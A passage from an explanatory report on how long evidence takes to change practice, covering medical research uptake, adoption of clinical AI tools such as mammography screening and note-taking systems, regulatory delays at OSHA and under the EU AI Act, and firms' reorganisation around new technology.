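| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 11 |
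| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 8 |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 18 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 13 |

The times range from 8 to 45 years, so the average describes few of the procedures well. The mean of the last column is about 20 years. The 15.6-year figure is lower because it comes from averaging the yearly increases, which gives more weight to the fast procedures. The method also assumes that use grows in a straight line from zero, although new practices usually spread slowly at first and then quickly.

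The method also mixes the two kinds of delay in the case of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. The 1971 trial was one of many small ones, and the first very large trial, with almost 12,000 patients in Italy, appeared only in 1986. Part of the 18 years between the 1971 trial and the 1989 figure was therefore spent waiting for more convincing evidence.

The 14 percent is less well supported, because it is a product of estimated losses rather than a count of the treatments that reached patients. Balas and Boren assumed that 18 percent of studies are lost before submission and 46 percent of the rest before acceptance, mainly because their results are negative. They then removed 35 percent of what remained for missing numbers and 50 percent of the rest for poor indexing in databases. Multiplying the remaining shares gives 0.82 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.5, or 14 percent. The 46 percent came from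 research on cocaine use in pregnancy, and the 50 percent from a search for trials on liver disease.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 studies of delays in health research and found that few were comparable. Some measured from ethical approval, and others from publication or a drug's discovery. Only one, by Balas and Boren, measured until doctors put a finding into practice. Morris and colleagues noticed that its estimate of six years for findings to reach textbooks was the bottom of a range that went up to 13. Using the top of the range makes the total about 23 years rather than 17.

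Two other studies also arrived at 17 years, but their agreement confirms the number less than it appears to. *How long does biomedical research take?* (2015) points out that the three studies measured different, though overlapping, parts of the process. One traced advances in the care of newborns back through four generations of citations, and another measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale.

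The 17-year figure spread anyway. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) put the delay at "about 15 to 20 years", citing Balas and Boren. In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) examined 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cited the review, and found that 77 cited it for the 17-year figure. *Supporting translation of research evidence into practice* (2023) mistakenly describes the sum as a study that lasted 17 years.

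There are few newer estimates. A team led by Khan looked at five practices in cancer control and found delays between publication and implementation of 13 years (advice to stop smoking) to 21 years (mammography), with an average of 15, according to *So what?*, a 2025 article on implementation science. All five practices came into use, so the average leaves out any that never did. In April 2026, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues published a plan in *Does It Really Take 17 Years* to test the 17-year claim on trials that informed recommendations.

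Long delays reduce the value of medical research, whatever the true average delay is. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British heart research produced health gains equivalent to a 9 percent annual return, assuming a 17-year delay. The return would have been 13 percent with a 10-year delay and 6 percent with a 25-year delay.

### How much recommended care patients receive

Researchers can also measure uptake without dating anything, by asking what share of patients get the care that guidelines recommend. McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003) did this on a large scale in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*. They telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 US metropolitan areas and, with written consent, obtained their medical records for the previous two years. Twenty trained nurses checked the records against 439 indicators that expert panels had approved,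 covering 30 conditions and preventive care. One indicator was whether a patient with a hip fracture received antibiotics on the day of surgery.

Patients received 54.9 percent of recommended care. The figure was 78.7 percent for cataracts and 10.5 percent for alcohol dependence. The share hardly differed between preventive, acute and long-term care, which suggests that the shortfall wasn't confined to one kind of medicine.

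The final sample was 6,712 people, 37 percent of those eligible. McGlynn and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure between participants and others. Medical records can also omit care, as when a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking but doesn't write it down. Figures for a single treatment can vary a lot with the patients studied. According to AAFP, the US association of family doctors, 45 percent of heart attack patients in the study received beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Balas and Boren's figure of 61.9 percent for the same treatment came from insurance plans.

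Later studies found similar gaps elsewhere. In Australia, the CareTrack study (2012) found that patients received appropriate care in 57 percent of encounters. In England, *Self reported receipt of care consistent with 32 quality indicators* (2008) reported results similar to the US ones for people aged 50 or more. Nobody has repeated McGlynn's full design in the United States, but David Levine and colleagues used national surveys to follow outpatient care there from 2002 to 2013. Recommended medical treatment rose only from 36 to 42 percent, while doctors became worse at avoiding unnecessary antibiotics.

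These figures cover care whose evidence was already in the guidelines, so most of the shortfall comes after discovery. In many cases, the guidelines had been available for years, and the gap had not closed by itself.

### Why doctors don't act, and what helps

To follow a recommendation, a doctor has to know about it, agree with it, be able to act on it and have a reason to do so on a busy day. Small losses at each step add up. If 86 percent of the doctors who reached each step got past it, only 55 percent (0.86⁴) would provide the recommended care, which happens to match McGlynn's result.

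Balas and Boren describe some of these losses. A general doctor would have had to read 19 articles a day to keep up with the relevant journals, and three quarters of doctors in one survey admitted trouble with the statistics. Doctors can also reasonably disagree with a recommendation. Only 4 to 13 percent of patients who had heart bypass surgery would have qualified for the trials that established its value, so a surgeon had to judge whether the results applied to the rest. Doctors also need the right equipment and staff. A clinic without a retinal camera, for example, can't examine diabetic patients' eyes. Incentives matter too, because many systems pay for a visit whether or not the doctor gives the recommended advice.

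Researchers have tested remedies in hundreds of trials, with modest results on average. Balas and Boren cite a combined analysis of 33 studies and 1,547 clinicians, in which reminders raised the use of preventive care by 13.1 percentage points. The gain was 18.3 points for flu vaccination and 5.8 for cervical smears. A larger review of computer reminders by Janice Kwan and colleagues, published in the *BMJ* in 2020, covered 122 trials and found an average gain of 5.8 points.

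Audit and feedback means measuring what doctors do and showing them how it compares with a standard or their colleagues' practice. In a 2012 review of 140 trials by Noah Ivers and colleagues, the median improvement in practice was 4.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.5 to 16. Feedback works better when it comes often, from a respected colleague, with a specific goal and a plan, and when performance was poor to begin with. Researchers had established the average effect by about 2003, but in many later trials they tested feedback again without learning much about how to improve it.

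A gain of five percentage points would lift 55 percent to 60, so reminders alone won't close the gap. Sustained pressure from several sources can do more. US insurance plans began to publish the share of their heart attack patients who received beta-blockers, and that share rose from about 62 percent in 1996 to over 96 percent in 2005. The body that collected the figures then retired the measure because almost every plan did well. Guidelines, hospital programmes and publicity also encouraged the use of beta-blockers, so it's hard to say how much the published figures contributed.

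### Two fast changes

In March 2020 doctors knew of no treatment that prevented deaths from COVID-19. They disagreed about steroids, which calm the immune system, and the World Health Organization advised against using them routinely. The British RECOVERY trial, which enrolled its first patient on 19 March, compared several existing drugs with usual care. More than 170 hospitals took part, and the trial used a short form and made few demands on staff.

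On 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a steroid on sale for about 60 years, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3 percent died within 28 days with the drug and 41.4 percent without it, so treating about eight such patients prevented one death. The drug cost about £5 per patient. Britain's chief medical officers told hospitals to use it on the day of the announcement, before the trial's results had appeared in a journal.

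Lack of evidence, rather than slow adoption, had held back this treatment. Hospitals already had dexamethasone, but nobody knew which patients it helped. Among patients who needed no oxygen, a slightly higher share died with the drug than without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but it gave doctors no reason to treat everyone. The same trial found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors had already been giving to COVID-19 patients.

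Vaccines followed a similar course. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked in June 2020 whether an emergency could cut the time from research to use from 17 years to 17 months. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Companies saved much of the time by overlapping stages that normally follow one another, for example by building factories before the trials had finished.

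Use of hormone therapy fell almost as quickly. Millions of US women took oestrogen and progestin after menopause, partly because non-randomised studies had suggested that hormones protected the heart. In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative stopped its randomised trial of 16,608 women early. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, there were 8 more cases of invasive breast cancer, 7 more heart attacks or coronary deaths and 8 more strokes, but 5 fewer hip fractures. By the first half of 2003, US prescriptions for the pill used in the trial had fallen by two thirds from a year earlier.

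Dexamethasone had a clear result, a low price, an emergency and a single national authority behind it. Hormone therapy had no emergency, and thousands of independent US doctors made the decision with their patients. Both changes involved a result about serious harm, heavy news coverage and an action that needed no new equipment or training. These shared features are probably not a complete explanation. Beta-blockers were also cheap and easy to prescribe, and the 1982 trial found that they cut deaths after a heart attack by about a quarter, but 15 years later over a third of eligible patients in the insurance figures still went without. The difference may have been that beta-blockers had neither the emergency and national instruction that dexamethasone had, nor the alarm that patients felt about hormones.

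Speed also had a downside for some women. Participants in the hormone trial were 63 years old on average, and later analyses found a better balance of benefits and risks for women who start treatment before 60. Many younger women with severe symptoms had stopped treatment or never started it. In November 2025 the US drug regulator moved to remove most of its strongest warnings from hormone products.

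### When use comes before evidence

Slower adoption of two heart drugs would have saved lives in the 1980s. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors could see on a monitor that encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many prescribed the drugs in the belief that they would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief on patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, more than double the death rate among patients on placebo (26 of 743).

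Doctors had also widely used lidocaine to prevent dangerous heart rhythms after heart attacks. Morris and colleagues note that they did so for 25 years without evidence that it worked, while experts were slow to recommend clot-dissolving drugs, which did work. The same specialists can adopt one treatment too quickly and another too slowly, so a general campaign for faster uptake would speed up the use of unproven treatments as well as effective ones.

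The same pattern occurred in software with the Epic sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases in hospital use. Hundreds of US hospitals had access to it through the medical record system they already used, so they could adopt it without buying or installing much. A University of Michigan team published a large independent test only in 2021, after the tool was in wide use. In data from about 38,000 hospital stays, the tool raised an alert for 18 percent of patients, and only 12 percent of those had sepsis. It identified very few of the sepsis patients whom doctors had failed to treat promptly. Epic later changed the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

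### AI in clinics in 2026

Bengio and colleagues write that medical AI systems with human-level diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years before wide use, because of regulatory approval, fitting the system into clinical work and training doctors. Their only source for the figure is a 2022 Brookings article by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis on why health care adopts AI slowly, which predates ChatGPT. Goldfarb and Teodoridis compared industries by how many job advertisements listed AI skills. That comparison can show that hospitals lag behind, but not how many years a diagnostic system takes to reach wide use. The estimate is plausible for some products, but actual delays vary far more widely.

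Breast screening has taken longer. By early 2020, researchers had published studies in which AI read stored mammograms about as well as radiologists. MASAI, a Swedish trial, then enrolled more than 100,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each image, as is usual in Europe. In the other, AI scored each image for risk, then two radiologists read the high-risk images and one read the rest. Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, with 44 percent fewer readings.

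Those results were not enough to show that women were better off, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore waited two years after each woman's screening and counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. Better hospital management could not have shortened that wait. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This showed that the AI method was no worse, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

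Some screening programmes adopted AI earlier, and others asked for more evidence. The Copenhagen region started using AI in routine screening in late 2021. The British government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women in February 2025. The trial partly repeats the Swedish work, but it should also produce new knowledge because British women attend screening less often than Swedish women and it tests several products.

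AI note-taking tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, spread much faster. A Kaiser Permanente medical group in northern California introduced one in October 2023, and within 63 weeks 7,260 of its doctors had used it in about 2.5 million consultations. Randomised evidence came later. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in late 2025, assigned 238 doctors to one of two tools or to neither. One tool cut the time spent on notes by about a tenth compared with having no tool, and the other had no clear effect. Doctors also noticed occasional errors that could have affected care.

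*Meeting the moment*, a paper on AI tools for diagnosis, sorts the conditions for adopting a tool into four groups: reason, means, method and desire. AI note-taking easily meets all four because it saves the doctor work and fits into an existing visit. Its mistakes are also easier to catch than the sepsis tool's, because the doctor was present at the conversation and can correct the draft. When the sepsis tool misses a case, no alert appears for anyone to check. Doctors will catch fewer mistakes in the notes if they stop reading the drafts carefully.

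Evidence on language models that give medical advice is falling behind the products. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) analysed 11,628 reports and found that the average time between a model's release and its evaluation grew from about four months to 18 months over three and a half years. The paper attributes this to researchers choosing older models for rigorous studies, which they could change. A closer analysis didn't support the more obvious explanation, slow peer review. A hospital that waits for good evidence may therefore get it only after the supplier has replaced the model.

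Testing the model alone may not be enough either. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), models answered multiple-choice radiology questions under different conditions. When they received clean evidence written by clinicians, accuracy rose from 73.5 to 94.1 percent and high-risk errors fell from 12 to 2.6 percent. Larger models and more computing time mattered less for safety. A hospital with disorganised records could therefore get dangerous answers more often than the published test suggests, and would have to run its own checks to find out.

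Utah is trying to collect evidence on an AI prescribing system while patients use it. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

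The number of cases reviewed at each stage limits how low an error rate reviewers can establish. If they find no serious error in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 cases without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent. This may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes cause a rash or a month of ineffective treatment. For a blood thinner, it could mean six in every thousand patients at risk of serious bleeding, so following the same schedule would mean handing over authority too early.

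## How long regulators and legislators take

Utah's prescribing pilot covers one company and a short list of skin treatments, so a few officials could settle its terms. Rules for a whole industry take much longer. If AI prescribing systems began to harm patients across the United States, officials would first have to notice the harm, then find out whether they could act under existing law and, if they couldn't, ask legislators for the power. An agency would draft a rule, consult the public and perhaps defend the rule in court. Engineers would have to agree on technical standards for testing the systems, and the agency would need staff who could inspect them. Patients would be safer only when companies changed their products, and some companies wouldn't do so until they were fined.

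*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which is mainly about how AI-controlled robots and other machines affect work, groups such delays into three lags. The observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see where the machines are in use and which tasks they have taken over. The institutional lag is the time from a confirmed signal of these changes to a substantive response. The distributive lag is the time until help, such as retraining or wage insurance, reaches the workers and regions that lost out.

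For Liu, the institutional lag ends only when authorities change an enforceable duty, open a formal review, or release money or other support. Speeches and early consultations don't count. Liu also suggests deciding in advance what will trigger a review. In a warehouse, for example, a review might start if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 percent.

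These thresholds are only illustrations, and Liu did not measure any of the lags. But the scheme helps to show that ordinary statistics on rule-making leave out the time before anyone noticed the problem and the time between a rule's publication and its first benefits. Researchers usually measure only from when an agency announces that it is working on a rule to when it publishes the rule.

### Fifty-eight workplace rules

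*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office, covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to get from its first public notice to the final rule. The slowest standard, on scaffolding, took 19 years.

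OSHA took about 54 of the 93 months to publish a proposal, so public comments and hearings on it came in the remaining 39 or so. Before it can propose a standard, OSHA has to gather evidence that the hazard poses a significant risk and that every affected industry can meet the standard and afford it. Its staff visit workplaces to collect evidence, but usually only where the employer lets them in. If they need a survey, designing it and getting it approved takes at least a year. Consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months.

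For part of that time, nobody was doing much work on the rule. The officials who lead OSHA typically stay for about three years, and new ones often change the agency's priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA put nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five, on a standard for ergonomic injuries, and other standards had to wait.

People can die during such delays. OSHA began work in 1977 on a rule that requires employers to lock machinery off while someone cleans or repairs it, and did not publish a proposal until 1988. The final rule took another 16 months. OSHA later credited the rule with a 55 percent fall in machinery deaths at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997.

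The fastest of the 58 standards took 15 months. OSHA saved time on the analysis by setting or updating exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once, but a federal court struck down the whole standard in 1992 because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance separately. Officials told GAO that the ruling discouraged them from combining standards again.

The average leaves out standards that OSHA had started but not finished. For example, OSHA began working on a standard for silica dust in 1997, was still working on it in 2012, and published it in 2016. Survival curves are meant to account for such unfinished cases.

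Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the standards, and those took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Some of that gap probably has other causes, because Congress excused at least three of the nine from certain procedures and is more likely to set a deadline for a rule it already wants.

OSHA's rulemaking process takes about 50 percent longer than that of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). That would put the EPA at about 62 months and the Transportation Department at 47 or less. CISA, by contrast, issued its patching directive eight days after the executive order behind it, but it was instructing other federal agencies and did not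 have to consult the public.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by intended use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, such as systems that screen job applicants. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and general-purpose models like the one behind it fit this scheme poorly because they have no single intended use. Member states and the European Parliament each added rules for such models, then negotiated until December 2023. France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The final Act appeared in July 2024, 39 months after the proposal, which matches OSHA's average for the same stage.

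The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but legislators delayed most of the duties so that companies and authorities could prepare. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start after two years for systems classified by their use, and after three for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act describes the duties for high-risk systems in general terms. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical details, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to a presentation by their AI committee, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, wanted them by April 2025, and later moved the deadline to August 2026. The first high-risk duties were due to start that same month, so companies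 would have had no time to apply the standards.

The delay was public by April 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). In its presentation, the committee attributed it to the technical complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and the large number of experts who had never written a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

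CEN-CENELEC announced the first standard in July 2026, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers quality management, or how a company organises and documents its development of AI systems. After publication, the European Commission checks each standard against the law before listing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. This one took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was about 18 months after the original deadline, and standards on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity were still to come.

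In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The Commission wanted to tie the new start date to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates. They had expected to agree in late April 2026, but disagreed about the list of products already covered by safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

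The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) leaves the timetable as follows.

| Duty | Original start | Start now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about AI use and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
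| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox for each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties, systems classified by use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Negotiation took up most of the period to July 2024, and the next two years were a planned transition. Legislators then delayed the first high-risk duties by a further 16 months because, according to the regulation's preamble, the standards were late and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

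The original date was still possible despite both problems, because companies can show that they comply without using the standards. Legislators chose to wait for the standards because they decided that complying without them would cost companies too much. The change of date also makes Kim's model out of date, since it assumed 90 percent coverage by August 2026.

The postponement also lets more products qualify for an exemption, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply until their makers significantly change the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

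### US states and Congress

California's legislature acted faster, though its first attempt failed. In February 2024 a state senator introduced a bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and the governor vetoed it that September. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It took effect in January 2026, about 23 months after the first bill was introduced and roughly a year after SB 53 was. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in May 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026.

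State laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. A federal AI law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

Even then, the law might leave the details to an agency. If Congress passed it in mid-2027 and the agency took 93 months, OSHA's average, the rules would appear in early 2035. At OSHA's 55-month average for standards with a deadline, they would appear in early 2032. OSHA is unusually slow, so these dates are pessimistic, but the timing may depend heavily on whether Congress sets a deadline or writes the main duties into the law itself.

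### More work for the courts

Courts decide challenges to new rules, and agencies often need courts to enforce existing ones. AI may be adding to the courts' workload before it helps them handle it. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer before and after ChatGPT's release, using about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts between the 2008 and 2025 fiscal years, excluding prisoners' petitions.

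That share rose from 11.3 percent to 16.9 percent and reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of the data. Before the release it had been almost flat, and afterwards it grew by about three percentage points a year. The average number of cases filed without a lawyer rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. The increase remained after adjustments for court district, type of case and the COVID-19 pandemic.

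The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, so Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The test combined three features that tend to mark AI-written text: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase over that earlier level. Excluding complaints written on standard court forms, 13.9 percent of the later complaints showed signs of AI by this measure.

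About 35 percent of the later filings were in excess of the old quarterly average. Visible AI drafting therefore seems to explain less than half of the increase, even if nobody would have filed those complaints without AI. But the two percentages cover different sets of cases, and the test would miss people who used AI for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

The flagged complaints cited more law than the others but did worse. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and 47.8 percent ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39.0 percent of the others. They were no more likely to win. These figures cover only finished cases, and many recent ones are still open. AI may have helped people write more polished complaints about weak cases, or encouraged them to file cases they would otherwise have dropped.

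The effect on courts' workload is less certain. Total cases rose by only 2.9 percent, and the study did not measure judges' or clerks' hours. A case that ends early may take little time, but someone still has to read each complaint and check its citations, and a self-represented plaintiff has no lawyer to filter out hopeless claims. Like the software maintainers who receive long AI-written reports, courts have to examine documents that are now much easier to produce.

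Plaintiffs can start using a chatbot right away, but a court first has to deal with purchasing rules, ethics and reliability. Cohen-Sasson recommends staff training and better procedures for sorting cases, and opposes a ban on AI-written complaints. A ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt people with good claims who can't afford a lawyer.

### Ways to respond sooner

Emergency powers let an agency issue a rule before consulting on it. OSHA can issue a temporary standard that takes effect immediately if workers are in grave danger, but has to replace it with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned at least part of five. OSHA estimated that one of the five, on asbestos, would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court considered the estimate too uncertain. OSHA issued no more until the COVID-19 pandemic. In January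 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its emergency rule requiring large employers to mandate vaccination or regular testing.

The US agency for mine safety has a similar power and has used it more successfully. Between 1987 and 2012 it issued five emergency standards, and nobody challenged them in court. It oversees a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so it knows much more about the hazards. Emergency powers are probably most useful to an agency that has already shortened the time it takes to notice a hazard.

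The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices that use AI in advance. Congress confirmed this power in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance two years later. The manufacturer writes a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they might bring. For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on new images and release the new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can release such updates without a new application.

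The FDA therefore has to judge the tests before anyone has seen the results, and relies on the company to run them properly. A poorly chosen test could let through a series of bad updates. The plans also suit narrow products best, because a maker can't easily list in advance all the ways a general medical chatbot might change.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority. Officials can learn how the system works before it goes on sale, and Utah's prescribing pilot has a similar purpose. But each trial takes up specialist staff's time, and results from a few closely watched volunteers may not apply to the whole industry. Sandboxes can also be late, as the EU's new deadline for them shows.

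A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This makes it easier to pass a rule early, because a mistake won't last forever. But companies may put off investing in compliance if they expect the rule to lapse, and legislators have to find time to renew it. The AI Act gives the Commission five-year powers to update parts of the law, such as the conditions for classifying a system as high-risk. Those powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. Automatic renewal avoids an accidental lapse but removes most of the pressure to review the powers.

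Updates under these powers can be much faster than new legislation. Once the Commission adopts an update, Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and they can extend this period to six months.

Legislators can also leave technical details to a standards body, as the EU did in the AI Act, so that engineers can revise them without a new law. But this can simply move the delay to a later stage, as it did with the Act, and it gives influence to unelected people. In a case before the European Ombudsman, the complainant had questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency and the range of experts on the AI committee.

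To save time, CEN and CENELEC have introduced an exceptional shortcut, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public consultation on a draft is positive, they can skip the final vote and put off dealing with the comments until the next version. Companies get the standard sooner but may have to work with faults that commenters have already pointed out.

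### Disagreement and premature rules

Some delays exist because people want different things, and faster procedures, more staff or better software can't settle that. OSHA finished its ergonomics rule a year after proposing it, but Congress then cancelled the rule. California's 2024 bill passed the legislature within seven months but failed because the governor opposed it.

Delays also happen without disagreement. The EU's standards committee had an agreed task, and much of its delay came from its members' inexperience and the difficulty of the subject. When legislators agree, they can move quickly. The EU's new bans on AI-generated sexual images took effect about a year after the Commission proposed the omnibus. Money and deadlines can speed up the work that follows a decision, but when a rule is still undecided, its opponents have to be persuaded or outvoted.

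The other objection, which follows from Collingridge's dilemma, is that early rules can target the wrong thing. If the EU had passed its 2021 draft of the AI Act before ChatGPT appeared, the Act would have had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators would have had to reopen it almost at once. Even the final version needed corrections. From February 2025 it required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but in 2026 legislators weakened this to a duty to support such learning, partly because of the burden on small firms.

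Mistakes like these do less damage if legislators correct them, but often they don't. In its first two years, OSHA could adopt existing industry standards without the usual consultation, and it adopted many. By 2012 most of these had not changed, despite decades of new technology. The EPA, by contrast, must review its technology-based standards for hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years. AI rules would need much more frequent reviews, since ChatGPT was only four years old in December 2026. Each review would need some of the same specialists who write and enforce the rules.

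Early rules also differ in how much harm they do if they turn out to be wrong. A duty to report incidents or disclose where AI systems are in use takes companies some time and gives officials evidence for later rules. A detailed requirement for how to build a system is riskier, because companies may design their products around it and then resist changes to it.

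## How firms and public agencies reorganise around AI

Companies also build their daily work around the technology they already have, and they may gain little from a better one until they reorganise that work. The standard example is the electric motor. In the late nineteenth century, a typical US factory had one large steam engine. It turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power to the machines. The shafts had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

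In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how US factories switched to electric power. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving US factory machinery. Their share reached about half around 1920. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine for repair while the rest kept running. Most of this required a new factory, so owners whose old factories still made money had good reason to wait.

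In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. This average is a poor forecast for AI because it includes old technologies that reached poor countries very late, and newer technologies spread faster. It also measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its launch. The remaining delay is closer to the one Paul David described in factories, which were slow to reorganise around electric motors.

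### Why productivity can fall first

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why a useful technology can make productivity figures look worse at first. Firms have to invest in new processes, training and data, and official statistics leave out most of that investment.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of services a year. It assigns some of them to redesign the work around AI, and in the fourth year all 100 serve customers using the new process.

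| Year | Staff serving customers | Staff redesigning the work | Measured output | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | $9.5 million | $95,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | $11.5 million | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in the second year because the measure leaves out what the ten employees produced. If their work was worth what it cost, the company still produced $10 million, $1 million of it as a better process. In the fourth year, the measured gain of 15 percent is an overstatement, because it depends on $1.5 million of earlier work that nobody recorded as capital. If a fair yearly charge for using that capital is 20 percent, or $300,000, the real gain is 12 percent.

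Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this reasoning to computers and software. They estimated that by the end of 2017 US productivity was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed. But a company that invests in a useless system will see the same dip in productivity in its second year, so a manager can't tell from the dip alone whether to continue.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Growth has been steady and slightly faster than businesses planned. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and early May, 20 to 23 percent expected to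 be using AI six months later.

Other measures are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with payment records from Ramp, which handles business spending, and with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of workers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026).

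| Who counts as an adopter | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
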